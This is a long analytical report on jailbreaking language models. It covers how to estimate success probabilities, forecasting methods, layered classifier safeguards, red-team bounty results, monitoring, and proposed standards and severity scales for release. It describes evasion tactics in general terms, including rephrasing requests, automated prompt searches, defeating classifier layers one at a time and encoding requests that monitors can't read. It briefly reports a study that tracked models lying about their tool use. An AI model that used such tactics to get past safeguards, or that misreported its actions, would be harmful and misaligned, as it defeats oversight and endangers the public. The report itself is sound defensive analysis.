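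Some of the increase may also come from the judge's mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that false verdicts accumulate just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success among 10,000 refusals.

The elicitation probability also depends heavily on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Some rephrasings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic views, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance of giving one to the most successful rephrasing. A model therefore has no single p, which is a problem for the first step of the argument.

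### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own p. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they wanted to use a small test to predict what a much larger number of prompts would do. They defined two main measures of risk for n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
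- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one forbidden answer if the model answers each prompt once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first prompt, and so on.

If three readers each send the publisher's chatbot a prompt, with elicitation probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 20%, the worst-query risk (the highest of the three) is 20% and the aggregate risk (the chance that at least one prompt succeeds) is 20.2%. If a million readers each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million probability, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high when no single prompt was very effective.

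The researchers forecast these risks from how the elicitation probability rises among the most effective test prompts. Suppose the publisher tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the best one in 100 reach a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the single best reaches 10⁻². The exponent has halved, from −4 to −2, as the prompts became ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻¹, or 10%, and one in 100,000 will reach 10^−0.5, or about 32%. The publisher can therefore predict that someone will find a prompt that works about a third of the time, even though no prompt in the test worked more than 1% of the time.

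The halving is a made-up example, and the real rate of change depends on the model and the request. But whenever the exponent shrinks by a constant factor in this way, a graph of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of n is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values in each test and extended it. They based this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under this theory, the maxima of many distributions approach one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line.

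The researchers tried the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts intended to get the information. They then calculated how likely two Claude models were, before and after safety training, to respond with a specific sentence containing that information.

Misuse forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34%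 of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

Checking for a sentence chosen in advance is a poor way to detect a successful jailbreak, because a model can give the same information in other words. So in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. When no test prompt had worked at least half the time but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases. A keyword doesn't establish harm either, since a safety warning could contain it.

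The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will later receive, and that attackers don't adapt to the model, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, not billions, and the Claude 3 and 3.5 models they studied are far weaker than today's. They also tested the models without a separate classifier, so the results don't show how often a prompt would get past one.

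### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on toxic prompts from the WildChat conversations. They measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They identify two assumptions that can fail. The straight line may bend beyond the tested range, or real users may send a rare kind of prompt that the test didn't include. If one reader in 100,000 asks for the murderer as an anagram and the publisher's 1,000 test prompts contain no anagrams, the line can't predict how well anagrams work. The forecast is then too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. Patches that cover only known types of jailbreak have a similar problem.

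Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make the forecast accurate. They tried this in a game much like the publisher's, in which a model must keep a password secret. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. Nobody has shown that this works on a leading model under real attack.

Angell and colleagues based their forecasts on estimates of whether an answer was harmful, not on a fixed sentence. They predicted the worst cases reliably. But they split their rephrased requests at random between the test and the prompts to be predicted, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both, which makes prediction easier than it would be with new requests.

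OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method, which replays old conversations from real users with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. The researchers predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but it occurred 35.2 times.

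OpenAI's method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day. OpenAI also warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model. Those conversations would contain few examples of a jailbreak invented later. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming.

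All these probabilities depend on the mix of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long answers. Their results changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn readers not to treat the figures as rates for real use. The same caution applies to multiplying p from a jailbreak test by a company's number of users.

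### Attempts that are not independent

The chance of at least one success also depends on how the attempts are related. In each row of the table, people make a million attempts and the expected number of successes is one.

| How the attempts work | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each has its own one-in-a-million chance | 63% |
| One person uses a prompt that always works, and everyone else uses prompts that never work | 100% |
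| There is a 50% chance that nobody can succeed, and a 50% chance that each attempt has a two-in-a-million chance | 43% |
| Everyone submits the same prompt, which has a one-in-a-million chance of always working and otherwise never works | 0.0001% |

The second row shows that the argument isn't weakened if some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. If the attempts are independent and the average p stays the same, these differences can only increase the chance that at least one succeeds.

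Making more attempts matters less when the same uncertainty affects all of them. In the third row, going from one million attempts to ten million raises the chance of a failure only to 50%, and further attempts can't raise it higher. A developer that doesn't know whether attackers can find a jailbreak is in a similar position, because if they can't, having more attackers makes no difference.

The last row is an extreme case of dependence. If a million people paste the same prompt from a forum, their attempts are not independent, particularly if a classifier always gives that prompt the same score. The expected number of successes is still one, because if the prompt works, which is unlikely, it works a million times. Dependence can make the chance of any success much smaller than np, which is always an upper limit on that chance.

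A related mistake is to apply the simple formula to the average success rate across many different requests. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of a test's requests and a one in 100,000 chance on the other half. The average is about 5%, so the formula predicts that attacks will have succeeded on more than 99% of the requests after 100 attempts at each. They will have succeeded on only about half, because attacks on the easy requests succeed early and attacks on the hard ones almost never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown that varies between requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging over such differences makes the success rate rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts, roughly as a power law, though it disputes that real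 attacks follow a clean power law.

### Chances that are zero or change over time

The first step of the argument requires p to be greater than zero. This is usually true of the language model alone, because it gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability. But p may be zero for the whole system if a classifier blocks a certain prompt every time, however often it is submitted.

A positive p can also be too small to matter. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request harmfully in its original wording. Someone who repeated that wording a million times would have about a 0.0005% chance of getting a harmful answer. The argument therefore needs np to be large, which doesn't follow just from p being above zero and many people using the model.

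Patches lower p over time, which can keep the total chance of a success from approaching 100%. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a month, and if p never changes, the chance of at least one success is 70% after a year and keeps rising. If patches halve p every month, the expected numbers are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.2. The chance that anyone ever succeeds is then about 18%. Real patches are unlikely to work so regularly, and each new model can bring new weaknesses, but the example shows that a success isn't inevitable just because p stays above zero after every patch.

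Attackers who learn from their failures raise p, their chance of success on each attempt. An attacker with a constant one-in-a-million chance needs about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker starts with the same chance but doubles it after every ten attempts, about 160 attempts are enough. A formula with a constant p can therefore greatly underestimate the danger from one skilled and patient person.

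A successful attacker can also share the jailbreak. The value of p may be tiny for every user before anyone finds a reliable jailbreak, but once someone posts one, p is close to 1 for everyone who reads the post until the developer patches it. Sharing can therefore lead to thousands of further successes, though it doesn't change the chance of the first.

Despite these objections, the argument can still hold for a model with many users, but a developer needs evidence that the expected number of successes is large and that the attempts don't all depend on the same unknown. For today's leading models, that evidence is strong when the forbidden answer would do little harm, since people have already found jailbreaks of that kind in Fable 5. The evidence is more mixed for the most dangerous requests.

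### From a forbidden answer to a harmful act

So far, a jailbreak has counted as successful if the model gives a forbidden answer. That answer causes harm only if it is correct and useful, and the person who gets it wants to do harm, carries out the act, and isn't stopped in time. If a reader gets the murderer's name and never tells anyone, the publisher's safeguard has failed, but the mystery isn't spoiled for anyone else.

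The table shows two groups of malicious users over a year. All the numbers are invented. Each percentage applies to the people left after the previous step.

| Step | Fraud | Weapon capable of mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100,000 | 100 |
| Get a forbidden answer at some point in the year | 10% | 10% |
| Find that it helps | 50% | 10% |
| Escape detection | 80% | 50% |
| Carry out the act | 50% | 2% |
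| Expected number of acts | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one forbidden answer | Practically 100% | 99.997% |
| Chance of at least one act | Practically 100% | 1% |

In both columns, the safeguards almost certainly fail for somebody. For fraud, someone almost certainly also uses a forbidden answer to commit a crime. For the weapon, such misuse is unlikely in any one year, because the ten people who get an answer must still complete three more steps, and only one in 1,000 does.

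"Certain misuse" therefore follows only when the expected number of completed acts is well above one and those acts don't all depend on the same chance event. When there are few malicious users or the later steps are difficult, the same jailbreaks may support only a claim of "certain failure". The fact that every model has jailbreaks is not enough to conclude that a model will inevitably cause a disaster.

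But multiplying averages can also make the risk look too small. The people who are best at jailbreaking may also be best at judging the answer, avoiding detection and carrying out the attack. Suppose one of the 100 users in the weapon column is a skilled group with chances of 90%, 80%, 90% and 50% at the four steps. That group has a 32% chance of completing an attack, which raises the total chance from 1% to about 33%. An analyst who averaged each step over all 100 users and multiplied the averages would get only 1.4%.

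A shared jailbreak affects many users in a similar way. If somebody posts one that raises everyone's chance of getting a forbidden answer from 10% to 90%, the chance of a weapons attack in the original example rises from 1% to about 9%.

Whether the answer helps also depends on what the person could have done without the model, a question of capability gain. Some of the 2,000 frauds would have happened anyway, so counting all the harmful acts by people who used a jailbreak overstates how many the jailbreak caused.

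### Why a catastrophe changes the calculation

For fraud, the expected number of acts is the more useful figure. The thousandth fraud does about as much damage as the first, so a safeguard that cuts the number from 2,000 to 200 prevents most of the damage, even though at least one fraud is still certain to happen. Banks can also refund some victims, and the developer can use the early cases to improve its safeguards.

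If a weapon could kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of its use each year corresponds to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. The chance of even one attack matters most here, because no later improvement can undo it. Goertzel argues that people can usually recover from a software attack and repair the flaw, but that nobody can patch a pathogen after its release.

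A developer could therefore accept thousands of minor failures and still need extremely strong protection against one kind of request. Suppose it wants the yearly chance of a weapons attack in the original example to be at most one in 10,000. If the three later steps are unchanged, each of the 100 malicious users may have only a 0.1% chance of getting a forbidden answer that year, instead of 10%. If each makes 1,000 independent attempts, p must be about one in a million per attempt. The developer could hardly confirm this by testing, because the rule of three would require about three million independent attempts without a failure for 95% confidence.

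The last number in such a calculation, how often people go through with the crime, is usually the least certain. Fraud is common enough for investigators to study this, but very few people have ever tried to build a weapon capable of mass killing, so the 2% in the table could be far too high or far too low. With the other numbers unchanged, 0.1% would make the yearly chance of an attack about 0.05%, and 30% would make it about 14%.

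## Layered safeguards: making attacks costly and catching those that succeed

A jailbreak can exist and still not be worth finding, so developers can answer the impossibility arguments without refuting them. Few people will spend a weekend looking for a jailbreak that reveals only the murderer's name in a detective novel they could buy for $10. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, accepted that no system is perfect. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, he suggests asking instead, "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?"

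An attacker can compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with what it earns before it stops working. Suppose a fraudster spends $10,000 to find one and then earns $500 a day from it. If it works for 60 days, the fraudster makes a $20,000 profit. If the developer blocks it after ten days, the fraudster loses $5,000. The developer can discourage the attack either by making jailbreaks more expensive to find or by blocking them sooner. Anthropic tried to do both with Fable 5, and also tried to ensure that any non-universal jailbreaks were narrow.

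### How layers combine

In defence in depth, how much protection a second safeguard adds depends on which attacks it misses.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks, and a developer tests them on 10,000 attacks. The first misses 100. If the classifiers' failures are independent, the second misses 1% of those 100, so one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But attacks that get past one classifier may be more likely to get past another. If the second misses half of the 100, 50 get through. If both classifiers miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through.

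*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an article from the American policy group ARI, gives an example with five layers that each stop 90% of attacks. Only 0.001% of attacks would get past all five if the layers fail independently, an assumption the article states. But if 1% of attacks use a code that none of the layers can read, at least 1% will get through, which is 1,000 times as many.

Layers that fail independently in a test also may not stop attackers who adapt to the system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, defeated an academic system of layered open-weight classifiers one layer at a time, with a success rate of 71%. When an attacker can work through the layers separately, the effort needed for each adds up instead of multiplying, as with a padlock whose dials each click at the right digit.

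### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers for protecting Claude are among the best-documented layered safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them using a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals.

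A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also included ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. They could cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating more examples, without collecting real attacks by hand.

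The first system's output classifier scored an answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop the model partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one technique to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they report the total as more than 3,000 hours.

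None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but an engineering mistake had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. A classifier can therefore detect an attack correctly and still fail to stop it because of how it is connected to the model.

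The scores may overstate what participants obtained. In many of the best reports, participants earned points with very long answers or with questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. But participants earned the reward for a question once they had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

The researchers also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. These succeeded 16% of the time on a model without safety training. The rate was probably this low because many participants had changed the meaning of their requests to avoid the classifiers. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier layers.

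An attacker who gets some answers may still not get enough to finish a dangerous project. Sharma and colleagues consider a project with many steps and assume, based on their best participant, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They caution that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere, so the real protection may be much weaker.

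The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then built a more usable version to block chemical weapons requests, which produced the fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4% and the 0.38-point rise in refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the 2025 tests with human attackers covered only the prototype. The researchers tested the more usable version with a prepared set of automated attacks, including some techniques they had left out of its training.

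### The successor system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack several more practical systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows how much computing each system uses relative to the older design with separate input and output classifiers.

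| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

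Anthropic built its production system on the last design. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail. Four jailbreaks had done so against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each.

The reduction in cost is clearer than the improvement in security. If the production system were as easy to jailbreak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. Assuming independent attempts, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it were as easy to jailbreak as the third system, that chance would be nearly 50%. The bounty terms and some of the questions also changed between tests.

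For the third system, the result depended heavily on who was searching. No participant in its bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The production system also gives some evidence about whether safeguards fail independently. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needed almost no compute. A safeguard that uses different information can therefore add more protection than another safeguard of the same kind.

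### How much longer a jailbreak takes to find

AISI measures progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. They jailbroke the first with an already public technique but had to invent one for the second. AISI expected a beginner to need far longer.

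AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

Progress also varied widely between subjects and companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by AISI's red-team leader, Davies, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak if it can interpret a language or code that its monitoring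 system can't.

In the latest results, which concern hacking, jailbreaking took six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports that OpenAI later updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The seven hours in 2025 and the six hours in 2026 don't show whether progress has continued or stopped, because the types of misuse, the models and the testers' methods all differed. The 2025 figure is for biological misuse, which AISI says may be easier to block because such requests have fewer legitimate uses. The 2026 figure is for hacking. If requests outside biology often took ten minutes in 2025, six hours for hacking may be a large improvement.

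OpenAI reports further progress with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these are the company's own tests, and they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It leaves out the skill and software that his team had built over two years. He expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against determined attackers.

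### Catching an attack that succeeds

Since some attacks will get through, Sharma and colleagues recommend fast patching and monitoring alongside their classifiers. ARI notes that layered safeguards make attacks harder and more expensive but don't increase the attacker's risk of punishment. Monitoring can deter attackers by adding that risk, but only if someone notices the attack and can connect it to an account.

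Stored logs let a developer search for earlier uses of a jailbreak after learning about it. If someone reports a jailbreak on 20 August, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days, as Anthropic announced it would for Fable 5, can look for anyone who has used it since 21 July, see what they obtained and close their accounts. If an attacker used it only on 1 July, the developer will already have deleted the record.

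Logs can also expose an attack spread across conversations. A reader who asks the detective publisher's chatbot about each of 12 suspects in a separate conversation may learn who the murderer is without asking directly. The questions look suspicious only when read together. OpenAI says it made its safeguards better at using information from several conversations when it prepared Astra.

ARI also describes reviews by people and specialised language models after the user has the answer. These reviews can't withhold that answer, but they can take longer than a classifier that must act before the user sees it. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters much faster than the model doesn't apply to a reviewer with enough time to decipher a hidden request.

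A developer can also respond to suspicious behaviour before it is sure that someone is an attacker. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares other users the extra restrictions, but a security researcher flagged by mistake will lose legitimate help.

Account bans make repeated attempts harder. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system and found one high-risk jailbreak. If a developer closed each account after 100 attempts, that many attempts would require 1,980 accounts. Attackers can create or steal accounts, so bans work better when the developer checks identities or can recognise a banned user who returns.

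Bug bounties work best for people who want money or recognition. Someone who could earn more than $15,000 through crime, or who wants to build a weapon, has little reason to accept the offer.

All these measures depend on how quickly the developer responds. If staff read alerts only during office hours, an attack that begins at 6 p.m. on Friday may continue for 63 hours before anyone sees it at 9 a.m. on Monday. In that time, an expert as fast as AISI's could find a universal jailbreak and use it for two days. Round-the-clock staff could respond sooner, and an automatic system could suspend the account while they investigate. Retraining a classifier to block the technique may take longer, as in the 18 days before Fable 5's return.

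### When costs and monitoring are not enough

A high cost deters only attackers who can't afford it or who expect to gain less than they spend. Six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. That excludes the cost of building AISI's tools and experience, but a government could pay for those too. It could also spread its attempts across many accounts to make them harder to detect. Adding a few hours to the work of a jailbreak provides very little protection against such an attacker.

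Sharing a jailbreak also lowers the cost per attacker. If one person spends $10,000 finding it and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $10. AISI's comparison is an example, since the ten-minute jailbreak used a public technique.

Automation can also make new jailbreaks easier to find. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers using custom software to send thousands of prompts to a model until it answered a dangerous request it had refused. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking is automated too. Automated searches may save an expert's time but use more computing power, so measuring only human hours can make a model look easier to attack than it is. But a search that runs without an expert could let many more people carry out these attacks. Account bans and limits on repeated attempts would then matter more, because the software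 needs access to the model to learn from its failures.

An attacker may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. The stronger safeguards still help if that model is less capable. Anthropic claimed that its layers made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already available, a standard it could meet even if people used those other models for harm. But the benefit shrinks as other models become similarly capable.

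In 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the exact figure is uncertain. Once an open-weight model is capable enough for an attack, the attacker can use it without an account that a company could monitor.

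AISI argues that strong safeguards can provide an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available to attackers. For example, companies could use a leading model to repair their software before criminals get a similar model without safeguards. The delay helps only if companies make those repairs in time, and an attacker who can jailbreak the leading model doesn't have to wait.

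Monitoring also puts users' privacy at risk. Most people whose conversations a developer stores have done nothing wrong, and their prompts may contain medical details, legal advice or unpublished code. A thief could steal these records, and staff might read them while investigating a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledged that requiring 30-day retention carried "real costs for us with customers". Deleting logs sooner exposes less private information but gives the developer less time to discover an attack and find out who used it.

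## What "robust enough for public release" can mean

Developers, governments and their critics have not agreed on what "robust enough" means. The leading companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs additional safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them. The thresholds determine when safeguards are necessary, but not how well they have to work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. At least five standards could fill the gap, and they lead to different conclusions about whether Claude Fable 5 was robust enough in June 2026.

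### No known jailbreak

A government could allow a model on the market only while nobody knows of a jailbreak that works on it. This standard is easy to understand, requires no judgement about how severe a jailbreak is and gives the developer a strong reason to patch quickly. In David Sacks's account of the June dispute, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, which is close to this standard.

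The standard treats a jailbreak that extracts freely available information as seriously as one that extracts the information the safeguards are meant to protect. It also makes release easier to justify for a developer that runs no bug bounty and ignores reports, because that developer will know of fewer jailbreaks. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find, both before and after a release, but this standard would give companies a reason not to provide them.

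Under a standard that allowed no jailbreaks, Fable 5 would have failed almost immediately, since the security firm 0DIN found 11 working ones when the model came out. It could not have returned on 1 July either, because Anthropic accepted that people had found minor jailbreaks and expected many more. Claude Opus 4.8 would also have had to be withdrawn, since 0DIN counted 91 jailbreaks on it. Anthropic therefore seems right to warn that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

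### No known universal jailbreak

A more lenient standard allows narrow jailbreaks. The case for it is that carrying out a serious cyberattack or building a weapon takes many steps, and a technique that unlocks only one of them leaves the attacker stuck at the next. Fable 5 met this standard in June because thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

But a narrow jailbreak can still do enormous damage if it gets the model to reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of servers run. A model that meets this standard can also fail it a day later. Anthropic wrote on the night of the suspension that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

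A developer could meet the standard too easily, by ending the tests after its latest patch. If OpenAI successfully patched the universal jailbreaks that AISI had reported, GPT-5.6 Sol launched with no known ones, even though AISI expected to find more. The standard would need to specify who searches for jailbreaks and for how long, which would make it a standard for how much effort an attack takes.

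### A minimum cost of attack

A developer could instead have to show that finding a jailbreak takes more than a set amount of money or expert time. A model can meet this standard even if jailbreaks exist. Outsiders can use the standard to compare models, and developers get credit for making attacks harder.

It is hard to decide how much effort a jailbreak should require, since an amount that deters a fraudster won't deter a government or anyone who can copy a published jailbreak. Short tests may also overestimate the effort a patient attacker needs. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker of safety results in December 2026. The results showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

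In June, nobody had set a minimum cost for finding a jailbreak, and whether Fable 5 met one would have depended on which jailbreaks counted. Bug bounty participants had worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost more than $100,000, although AISI's progress in a brief test suggests that better attackers might have needed less. The Amazon researchers found their minor jailbreak within days. Fable 5 could therefore have met a high minimum for universal jailbreaks while failing a very low one for minor jailbreaks.

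### No capability gain beyond available tools

A standard based on capability gain would allow a model's release if jailbreaking it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. For example, a visitor gains nothing by tricking the publisher's chatbot into naming a murderer whom a popular encyclopedia already names. Unlike the other three standards, this one concerns what an attacker can do with the answer.

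This was Anthropic's main defence in June. In its own tests, weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5, so the jailbreak would have passed by this standard. But that result covers only the jailbreak people had found. A universal jailbreak could have given attackers the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, a very large gain. The likelihood of one again depends on how hard it would have been to find.

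### Two scales for grading jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in which capability gain matters most. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, released version 1.0 of a similar system, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both cover only hacking. The table compares how they score a jailbreak.

| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
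|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | 0 if existing tools do as well; 4 if the output matches a domain expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 if existing models and tools do as well; 3 if the attacker gets roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| How many tasks it works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability; higher if it works on many targets or kinds of attack | 0 if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it; 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
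| How easily it becomes an attack | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI models | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a beginner can start an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily attackers can find it | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; the maximum if it is public | 0 if it takes a great deal of computing, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

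Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, because adding points then has the same effect as multiplying risks. The exception is a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing. Its risk should be zero, but it would still keep its points from the other scores. The rule that stops the scoring corrects for this.

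The gain score is lower if only an expert could tell the jailbreak's good outputs from its bad ones, because the attacker still needs expertise. It is also lower if the output helps beginners but not experts, so it could understate the danger of a jailbreak that teaches thousands of beginners something every expert knows.

Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough to need a response, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a combination with other known jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's draft. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a harmless example of a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

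The Forum groups its first two scores as severity and the other two as likelihood, then adds them to reach a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that the capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. If someone jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic, the gain is zero, because black-market services already sell such attacks. The gain would be higher if the model made a more effective attack than those services do. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to a company's ordinary policies.

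The Forum's top score for gain compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, while its lowest score compares it with everything else available. As described, a jailbreak that fully unlocks a weak model could receive either score. The Forum may resolve this in a later version. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports that the Forum also planned to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

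Some scales don't use a baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score out of 10 that depends on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how faithfully the answers fulfil the request. In its example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The score doesn't depend on whether the information in the answers is new or already widely available, which makes it stable but less useful for judging harm.

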